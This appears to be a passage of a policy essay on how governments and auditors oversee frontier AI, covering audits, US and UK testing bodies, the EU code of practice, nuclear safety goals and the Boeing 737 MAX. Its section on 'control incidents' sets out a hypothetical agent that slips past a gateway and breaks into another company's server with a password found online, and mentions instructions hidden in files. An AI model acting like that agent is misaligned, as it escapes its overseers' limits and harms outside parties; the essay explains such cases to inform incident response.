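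A defence contractor's CMMC score measures how many requirements the company met, while an assurance level measures how much confidence the auditor's work can support. A developer could pass an AAL-1 audit easily and still have a serious problem that only a deeper examination would find. AVERI believes that even the best outside assessments of AI today lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It also wants auditors to examine the whole company, because a risk may come from how the company makes decisions rather than from any one model.

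California's enacted laws cover a company's internal controls but set no minimum depth for auditing them. An auditor could comply by reading a developer's policies or by watching its staff apply them for six months. The November recommendations, which include continuous assessment and broad access, are closer to the upper end of AVERI's scale. If legislators turn these recommendations into law, they could require each audit report to state its assurance level, so that a court or customer would know how thorough the audit was.

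## The case for a public technical institute

At a public institute, government scientists would test the models and help write the standards. Taxpayers, not developers, would pay them, so they would lose no fees by reporting bad results. An institute that tests every leading developer's models could also use what it learns from one to find gaps in another, which a verifier that has promised to keep a client's secrets can't easily do.

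The strongest argument for a public body is its access to classified information. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which facts a would-be bomb-maker is missing, and governments classify many of those facts. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a filter that detects worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's engineers developed the filter from the agency's list of warning signs, which a private auditor without security clearances could not have written.

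### The ARI blueprint

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. The federal centre for AI testing, then called CAISI, would supply technical analysis. The plan would cover only companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have begun or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their frameworks would have to address weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

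ARI separates two questions about audits that people often conflate. In its terms, compliance means that a developer follows its own framework, and adequacy means that the framework is good enough. The annual audits in Illinois mostly check only compliance. ARI would eventually let accredited private verifiers check compliance, but government staff would always be the only ones to judge adequacy, because that judgement shapes the next set of standards.

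Private verifiers would be introduced in phases. At first, government examiners would do all the examinations, since ARI sees no healthy market for verification yet. Later, each developer would also choose one accredited verifier for each risk area. In the last phase, two verifiers would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. Government staff would still do some of the examinations in every area, so that they could repeat a verifier's work and catch errors. Bova and colleagues' model of verifiers' incentives depends on the government being able to do this.

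The regulator could also halt a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

ARI expects government examiners to run short of time, but not competence, as the number of models grows. This is the plan's most doubtful assumption, given how the US government has treated its existing examiners.

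### Advising without regulating

ARI leaves open whether one agency should do all of this work or share it with others. There is a good argument for keeping the technical experts in a body that can advise but can't punish. When an examiner can fine a company, the company's lawyers will check every answer its engineers give. Aviation separates advising from punishing for a similar reason. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports, removed the names and passed on the lessons.

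Some evidence suggests that this can work in AI. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US centre had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, although the centre had no power to make it do so. But a developer has its own reasons to fix such flaws quickly, so this was a much easier test of the centre's influence than advice to delay a profitable model would be.

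Governments can ignore advice too. In 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The US centre, which is part of that department, seems to have tested the technology only days before. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

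ARI's division of labour would make the centre's analysis harder to ignore, because a regulator with real powers would draw on that analysis each time it revised the standards. A duty to publish the analysis and explain any departure from it would strengthen this effect.

### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The best-known precedent for a public body that translates without regulating is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its work on the Cybersecurity Framework. After Congress failed to pass a cybersecurity bill in 2012, President Obama issued Executive Order 13636 in February 2013. The order gave NIST a year to lead the development of a framework for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and banks, but no power to fine anyone who ignored it.

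NIST asked the public for comments and held five workshops around the country, where engineers and managers from industry discussed what already worked. It published a preliminary text in October 2013 and version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order. The work went quickly partly because the participants mostly arranged existing practices under common headings, and did not have to invent new defences or agree on how much security was enough.

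Version 1.0 of the framework had five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Version 2.0, released in February 2024, added a sixth, Govern, which covers how an organisation's leaders make decisions about risk. It was also written for organisations of every kind. The functions are divided into 22 categories and then into 106 outcomes, each with a code. For example, PR.AA-05, the fifth outcome in Protect's category on identity and access, is that people and programs have only the permissions they need. Organisations choose how to achieve each outcome, and NIST links each one to more detailed standards that describe a method.

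An organisation uses the framework by writing two profiles, one of its current security and one of the security it wants. Suppose a water company's operators all share one password for the pump controls. The current profile records this under PR.AA-05, the target profile calls for separate accounts with limited permissions, and the company adds the difference to a list of work to do. The organisation can also place itself in one of four tiers, from "Partial" to "Adaptive", according to how systematically it manages risk. The framework has no pass mark, so two companies can both truthfully claim to use it and have very different security.

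The text was voluntary, but it became harder to ignore over the next few years because others with power over companies used it. NIST therefore did not need enforcement powers of its own. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework. Banking regulators matched a self-assessment tool for banks to the framework's outcomes. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company can defend itself against some lawsuits over stolen data by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to the framework or another listed standard. Customers also began to ask suppliers about it.

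There is much less evidence that the framework reduced harm. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that the responsible federal agencies had determined how widely organisations used it in only 3 of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and had not started to find out in 9. Agencies had identified improvements from its use, or taken steps to identify them, in 5 sectors. Without knowing who uses the framework, nobody can compare users' losses with those of other organisations. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, since careful companies are probably more likely to adopt the framework.

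The framework shows that a public body can quickly produce a text that an industry accepts and others build on, but not that such a text prevents attacks. Finding out whether a voluntary framework for AI works would require better data from the start.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The same agency houses the US government's main centre for testing AI. The Biden administration created the centre in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out other frontier developers.

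In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This name fits a presidential order of 29 September 2026, which directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains.

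The mandate has changed along with the names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in the government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents the United States abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed the adoption of AI throughout the US economy first among the centre's focus areas, and the adoption of American AI abroad second. Staff who promote a product and also test whether it is dangerous have a conflict of interest, even if no company pays them.

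The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two years before. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack needed about $400,000 worth of model access, so 25 like it would use up the centre's whole annual budget:

$10,000,000 ÷ $400,000 = 25

A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, said at a hearing that the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that the centre would benefit from more money because the experts it needs can easily earn more in industry.

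Besides its money problems, the centre has lost two directors in quick succession. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The next director resigned after a few months. The staff still kept testing models, and Transformer describes their technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

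### Who does the secret testing

Most of the classified work goes to agencies other than CAISI. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and they only have to consult NIST's director. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, but the order rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

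According to NIST's page, the centre leads only on "unclassified evaluations". Classified threats are therefore a reason to prefer a public body, but in the US they are mostly a reason to prefer the NSA, an intelligence agency with little experience of explaining its decisions to the public. The centre may do more in practice than the order suggests, since CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the centre has a role in testing models before deployment.

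Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The concern is plausible, since the NSA has influenced a NIST encryption standard before. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers, but they depend on defence department contracts, so they would be less independent of the department than of developers.

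The government finished its testing framework by the August deadline but didn't publish it. Five Democratic senators complained that month about a "black-box" process, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. The test questions are worth keeping secret because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. But those reasons don't apply to the whole framework, and outsiders can't check whether a model met the standard if they can't read it.

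### Closer to the White House

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The head of NIST was serving as its acting director. Two former officials, who would not give their names because they feared for current staff, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

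Other coverage fits this account. Transformer reports that publication of model assessments stopped in June, and that in May the Commerce Department removed a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The halt may not have been complete, because NIST's site lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. It would be rather odd if the public could read the government's findings on Chinese models but not on American ones.

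The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It replied that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks and would ensure continued American leadership. An official had been more direct in October, when The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House. According to CNA's summary, the official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made.

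That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The centre had little say over Mythos and Fable, and its staff might have had more if they had worked near the people making the decisions. Some supporters also hope the move will bring more money. But an adviser who works close to a president needs a way to show that politics did not change the findings, and the simplest way is to publish them. Nobody outside the government can now tell whether an assessment was altered, or whether there was one.

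A public institute takes no fees from developers, but it depends on the government for its budget and answers to government officials. The claim that it serves no client is true only if the law protects it from the government of the day, and no such law protects the US centre.

### Turning "rogue AI" into a definition

The centre has continued its translation work in one area, the handling of AI agents that break out of their limits. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Five months later, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, set out ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies tied many of the measures to codes in the Cybersecurity Framework. The first measure, limiting an agent's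 access to what its task requires, has the same code as the water company's passwords, PR.AA-05.

Newspapers call such events "rogue AI", a phrase that engineers can't apply. The agencies instead define a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act.

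Suppose a developer is testing how well an AI agent repairs faulty software. The agent is allowed to use one test machine and a library of approved programs, and a gateway is meant to block everything else. The agent notices a mistake in the gateway's settings, connects to another company's server with a password it found online, and copies the corrected code from there.

The agent broke into another company's server, which is a control incident. The action was uninstructed, it got past the gateway that the developer had installed to define the task's scope, and it was significant on any sensible reading. It would still be a control incident if the server had belonged to the developer, because the definition does not require harm to an outsider. If the developer had found the faulty setting just before the agent could exploit it, the event would probably be a "near-miss", an occurrence that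 carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

Suppose the agent acted because an attacker had hidden an instruction in a file it was reading. The agencies count that as instructed, so it is not a control incident, although the break-in would still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The distinction is useful to researchers who want to know how often models misbehave without prompting, but it will matter much less to the company that owns the server. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion and the document's focus on developers over the outside companies whose systems agents have entered. The objection is fair, although Mitiga sells help with such incidents.

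Under the practices, the developer should then shut the agent down, pause similar agents and revoke the stolen password. It should keep the model's parameters and the logs so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Before restarting, the developer should replay the agent's steps to check that the repaired controls would have stopped it. It should also tell the other company and, voluntarily, the centre and the NSA. A summary in the National Law Review adds that people, and models from a different family, should cross-check the key facts.

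The one vague word in the definition is "significant". The agencies do not say how serious an action has to be to qualify, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work. A developer that wants to report fewer incidents can therefore set its own threshold for now. The National Law Review's summary predicts that the practices will still become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Framework came to be used in much the same way.

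### The UK AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom has the clearest example of a technical institute that advises without regulating. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities and try to defeat their safeguards, often before release. Developers give them access voluntarily, and the institute cannot stop a release or require a developer to fix a model. In 2024 it published Inspect, free software for running such tests, so other evaluators can use its methods without its help.

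It has more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, by Transformer's count, even though most of the leading developers are in the United States. Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times the US centre's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times.

The difference seems to show in the results. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from the US centre. The comparison is not conclusive, because a company may leave out findings that a government agency wants to keep private, and the two bodies have also tested models together.

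The British institute is also close to its government, but it continues to publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Working near the head of government therefore doesn't have to stop a technical body from publishing, and the problem in Washington is better described as a lack of publication and stable leadership.

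The institute's weakness is that it depends on developers' goodwill. A developer that dislikes its findings can release the model anyway, or give it less time with the next one, and Britain has no law to prevent either. The institute has done well partly because the leading companies have so far wanted its help, and it's hard to know how long they would keep wanting it if following its advice became expensive.

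### The European code of practice

In the EU, the public authority that organised the translation of the AI Act into a code of practice can also enforce the Act. This authority, the AI Office, recruited 13 independent experts to chair the drafting of the code for general-purpose AI models, including those who wrote its chapter on safety and security. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part after the first meeting in September 2024. The chairs issued three drafts for comment before publishing the final text in July 2025. They missed the Act's deadline by about ten weeks, a short delay compared with those of the European standards committees.

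Apart from security, Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, to "assess and mitigate" those risks and to report serious incidents. The drafters turned these duties into ten commitments. A developer worried about cyberattacks, for example, would go through the following steps:

| Step | What the code asks for | Example for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Consider four listed risks for every model, and look for others | Cyberattacks are on the list, with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
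| Analyse | Test the model, describe how harm could happen, estimate how likely and severe it is | Let the model try to break into practice networks |
| Decide | Compare the result with the developer's own risk tiers, plus a safety margin | The model falls in a tier that needs stronger safeguards |
| Mitigate | Add safeguards that hold up under attack | Block dangerous requests and give full access only to vetted users |
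| Report | Send the AI Office a Model Report, then reports of serious incidents | Report a serious breach within five days |

For example, the drafters translated Article 55's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The drafters set no comparable figures for the decision step.

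Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, unlike xAI and Meta. More than two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, but many are small firms whose models are far from the most advanced, so the safety chapter applies to only a few of them.

The Commission said that for the first year it would treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith and would help them comply. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers submit the Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how strictly its staff assess them.

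The case of the agent that broke into another company's server shows how much a regulator adds. In the United States, unless another law required a report, the agent's developer could follow the October practices and tell the government what the agent did, or decide that the event was not significant and say nothing. In the EU, a developer that had signed the code would probably have five days to report the breach and could be fined for hiding it.

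## The case against handing these decisions over

The drafters of the EU code could translate "without undue delay" into a number of days, but they left each developer to set its own limit on risk. Some critics think no translation body should set that limit either, because it is a political decision. Their argument has four steps:

1. A standard for "acceptable" risk decides who will bear harm, and how much.
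2. Elected or publicly answerable bodies should make decisions of that kind.
3. Technical committees are neither elected nor publicly answerable.
4. Legislators should therefore not leave the translation of "acceptable" to them.

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argued that the real rule-making under the Act would probably happen in standardisation. In theory a company could ignore the standards and interpret the law for itself, but following them is cheaper and safer. For *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Galvagna asked people who write standards what they would do with words like "acceptable". Galvagna interviewed only seven people, in early 2022, when the committee for the AI Act had barely begun work, but their answers are still the most interesting evidence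 on the question.

### Hot appliances and shortlists

One interviewee, Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC, worked on an international standard for how hot the surfaces of household appliances may get. ANEC presented evidence from burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe. Industry representatives preferred to keep them, in Giovannini's view because thicker or different materials would cost more. Giovannini represents one side of the dispute, but whichever side was right about the burns, a committee that sets a temperature limit is trading manufacturing costs against injuries.

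AI standards raise the same problem. James Davenport, a computer scientist who represents the British standards body on the European committee, gave the example of software that shortlists ten job applicants from 80 men and 20 women. The program could pick five of each, which gives each woman a one in four chance and each man one in sixteen. Or it could pick eight men and two women, in proportion to the applicants, which gives everyone a one in ten chance. Davenport pointed out that no British or EU law specifies which is right, yet a programmer has to choose one.

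Most of a standard, however, consists of technical details that no parliament needs to debate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) mentions that the US standard for children's car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and gives the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). The first step in the sceptics' argument is therefore true of some clauses and false of many others, which limits how much of the work they can reasonably object to handing over.

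### Committees that agree with their critics

The EU officially accepts the sceptics' second step. Under its product law, legislators are supposed to make the political choices and leave only technical ones to standards bodies. The Commission gives the maximum permitted exposure to a hazard as an example of a political choice. The law on recreational boats, for instance, sets maximum noise levels in decibels. The draft AI Act instead required that the risk left after a developer's precautions be "judged acceptable", without setting a maximum.

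In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, Veale went through the draft Act article by article and listed what a standards committee would have to decide, such as which groups to check for harm and how unsure a system must be before it warns its user. Veale argued that setting a figure for that uncertainty is a value judgement, and that a committee that leaves the figure to developers has not really written a standard.

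Committee members mostly agreed that these choices were not theirs to make. Ansgar Koene, who convenes one of the working groups, told Galvagna that experts "dance around" phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to settle them. David Filip, who works on standards for Huawei, said a committee can work out how to minimise the number of workers killed by machinery, but not how much surveillance of workers is acceptable to prevent an injury. The committee instead planned to write procedures setting out which steps a developer should take and how to document them.

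The European Commission's review criteria push committees in the same direction. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements and should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A committee cannot meet both criteria when the law requires risk to be "acceptable" and nobody has specified how much risk is acceptable.

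Keeping political choices away from committees, as the sceptics want, only helps if a public body makes those choices instead. If neither a committee nor the legislature sets a limit, the developer does. Galvagna recognised this and proposed that the Commission write its own specifications after consulting widely, or that the EU create a benchmarking institute to decide how to measure risks to people's rights and which levels are acceptable.

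### Who sits on the committee

A more representative committee might have a better claim to make these choices. Most of the experts in European working groups are company employees, according to Galvagna, and civil society organisations have no vote. A trade union representative who commented on a 60-page standard found the union's suggestions in a single footnote. (Filip says that even engineers from industry are lucky to get one to three lines into a final text.)

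The European Commission disputes that industry dominates. It cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the AI committee's experts. It also funds consumer, environmental and labour groups to take part. But the Commission holds no official figures on the committee's makeup, and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

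Better representation would improve the standards. It would not give the committee a mandate, though, since nobody voted for the consumer groups either.

### What the final Act changed

The final Act still requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but sets no acceptable level. Participants in standardisation must seek a balanced representation of interests (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, which is much less than creating an institute with the authority to set thresholds.

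The provision that best supports the sceptics is the European Commission's power to write "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. *Article 41* lets the Commission use this power if the standards are late or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", among other grounds. The power extends to general-purpose models. The Commission must first consult an advisory forum, and it can't act if a reference to a standard covering the same requirements is already in the Official Journal or due there soon.

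The European Commission, a public authority, can now make the choice itself, but it has been reluctant to. The standards were late enough to justify using this power, yet the Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The European Parliament and member states can formally object to a published standard, but the Commission decides how to respond.

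### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

In 2022, Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have left the department responsible for industry to write most of the rules later, without further debate in Parliament. Companies, unions, academics and civil society groups all objected that they could not judge such a law.

Critics objected to the Canadian plan even though it arguably satisfied the sceptics' second step, since the department answers to an elected minister. Just Security concludes that they objected to the missing content, not to delegation itself. On that reading, legislators should settle the main limits, or at least the criteria for setting them, before they vote. The case doesn't show that this objection alone can defeat a bill. The government had already offered amendments listing classes of high-impact systems, and the bill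 lapsed when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025.

### The nuclear safety goals of 1986

The best reply to the sceptics is that a public authority can make the political choice and then hand over the rest. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, did this for reactor accidents. Its statute requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which is no more precise than the AI Act. After Three Mile Island, the NRC held workshops on how safe a reactor should be, published a proposal for comment in 1982 and tried out a revised version for two years. In August 1986 it adopted a policy statement on safety goals. The NRC's five commissioners are unelected, but the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them.

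They decided that people who live near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and defined "significant" numerically. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

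Engineers could then work out what this meant for a plant. A reactor's designers can't measure deaths among its neighbours, but they can estimate how often its core would be damaged and how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before people could evacuate. The NRC's staff later set targets for both and checked them against the goals:

| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
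| Ordinary risk per person per year | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Limit chosen by the commissioners (0.1 per cent of that) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plant-level target, per reactor per year | Large early release: 10⁻⁵ | Core damage: 10⁻⁴ |
| Chance that such an accident kills a given neighbour | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Resulting risk (target × chance) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

Both results are below the limits. The ordinary risks come from death statistics, and the chance of killing a neighbour comes from studies of how material would spread from existing plants. An engineer who disagrees with either figure can produce better data, but no data can show that 0.1 per cent is right and 1 per cent is wrong, so the political choice was mostly the choice of that percentage. In aviation too, regulators chose the one-in-a-billion limit and left the method to a committee.

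A core-damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would also have met the cancer limit, because 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.004 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The stricter target of 10⁻⁴ therefore reflects a further judgement about how often a core may melt, even if hardly anyone dies. For a fleet of 100 reactors, it allows one such accident a century on average. The commissioners endorsed the target themselves in 1990, which was sensible because the public would certainly have had a view on it. Their two health limits also leave out the loss of homes and farmland, which was a large part of the harm at Fukushima.

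The NRC used its safety goals to guide its rules but never made them the legal definition of "adequate protection". The sceptics can therefore fairly say that even this regulator did not translate its central legal term into a number. Still, the NRC showed that officials can publicly state a target level of risk and that engineers can use it.

### How much help with weapons a model may give

The same division can be tried on the question of how much help a frontier model may give someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers face this question with every new model, and each currently answers it in its own safety framework.

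Suppose a legislature decides that a model must not double the chance that a person with basic training in biology completes the difficult steps, compared with the same person using the internet. Evaluators can take over from there. They choose harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills, recruit volunteers and randomly give half of them the model. If 5 per cent succeed without the model, the limit is 10 per cent with it. A statistician can work out how many volunteers each group needs:

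(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the usual values for a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling. With these values, the trial would miss a model that really doubled the success rate one time in five. To miss it only one time in a hundred, the evaluators would need about 1,010 volunteers in each group. The larger trial costs the developer more money and takes longer, while the smaller one leaves the public with more risk. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius find this kind of choice under uncertainty inside technical safety standards, and a statistician has no special authority to make it.

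The legislature, or a regulator that answers to it, would therefore have to decide, at a minimum, how much extra help is too much, how certain the test result must be, and how many legitimate questions from vaccine researchers a developer may block to stay under the limit. Evaluators can choose the tasks, train the graders, try to get past the model's safeguards and report the result with its margin of error. They can, with good reason, keep the tasks secret while the limit is public. ARI's proposal comes fairly close to this division, since it reserves judgements about adequacy for government staff.

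However, the nuclear method relies on a kind of estimate that isn't available for AI. The NRC could start from an acceptable number of deaths and let engineers work backwards, because they had a reasonable estimate of how many people living nearby a given release would kill. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many attacks would follow if amateurs succeeded 10 per cent of the time instead of 5. That depends on how many people would try, which intelligence agencies would have to estimate and may not be able to estimate well. A legislature therefore has to set a limit on the test result itself, rather than set an acceptable number of deaths and leave the rest to evaluators. It would need technical advice before deciding and would probably have to revisit the limit as the tests change.

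## Can an outside body learn enough about the system?

A legislature can set a limit on a test result, but someone still has to know whether the test measured the right thing. For a frontier model, the people most likely to know are the developer's own staff. The developer knows things about its system that the overseer needs to know but doesn't, a problem usually called information asymmetry.

An overseer may lack knowledge for several reasons, which need different remedies. The developer may withhold a fact. The overseer may have the fact, perhaps deep in a long log, but not see what it means. Or nobody may know it, including the developer, in which case there is no information asymmetry and openness won't help.

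Private verifiers and public institutes depend most on developers disclosing facts, because their staff are outsiders. An industry-owned body such as INPO gets members to be frank by keeping its ratings confidential, so it depends more on its visiting reviewers understanding what they see. Expert committees do not need any one company's secrets, but they write down what engineers have already learned, so they have little to write when nobody knows how to measure a risk. People who want legislators to set the limits face the same difficulty.

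### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has far too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so US law lets it delegate some of the checking to private individuals, including the manufacturer's own employees. The FAA used to appoint these people one by one. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which let it choose and manage the employees who acted for the FAA, while the FAA oversaw the arrangement as a whole. Around the time of the MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under the authorization, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

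In theory, having the regulator's representatives work inside the company is a very good way to address information asymmetry, because they can see much of what the company knows. It fails if they don't report what they see to the regulator.

Boeing developed the MAX quickly to compete with a more efficient Airbus, and wanted airlines to be able to switch to it without training their pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if that training was needed.

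The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. In its original form, MCAS acted only in extreme manoeuvres at high speed. It required both a high g-force and a steep angle between the wing and the airflow, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

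In March 2016, after test flights showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It dropped the g-force condition and let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. One faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS repeatedly.

Boeing's engineers had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. They kept that rating after the change. If they had rated it catastrophic, the FAA's rules would have forbidden a design in which a single faulty sensor could trigger the system. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the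 MAX found that Boeing never gave the FAA this test result.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and its flight-test staff knew that Boeing had extended it. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that neither key FAA certification engineers nor the staff who decided how much training pilots needed knew about the change. Boeing had not submitted certification documents that described it. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX also asked the FAA's training staff to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

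On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 MCAS responded to another false sensor reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash that followed killed 157 people.

Better information would have helped the certification engineers, who never properly examined the version of MCAS that Boeing sold, but the problem was not only a lapse in communication. Notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting show that employees worried the FAA might demand more certification work and more training if they presented MCAS as a new function, and decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who represented the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA had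 a legal right to ask for anything these employees knew, but it did not know what to ask, and they had reasons not to volunteer it.

The FAA failed in a different way after the first crash, when it had the most important fact but misjudged what to do about it. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that the fault, if not fixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already reminded pilots of the emergency procedure, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

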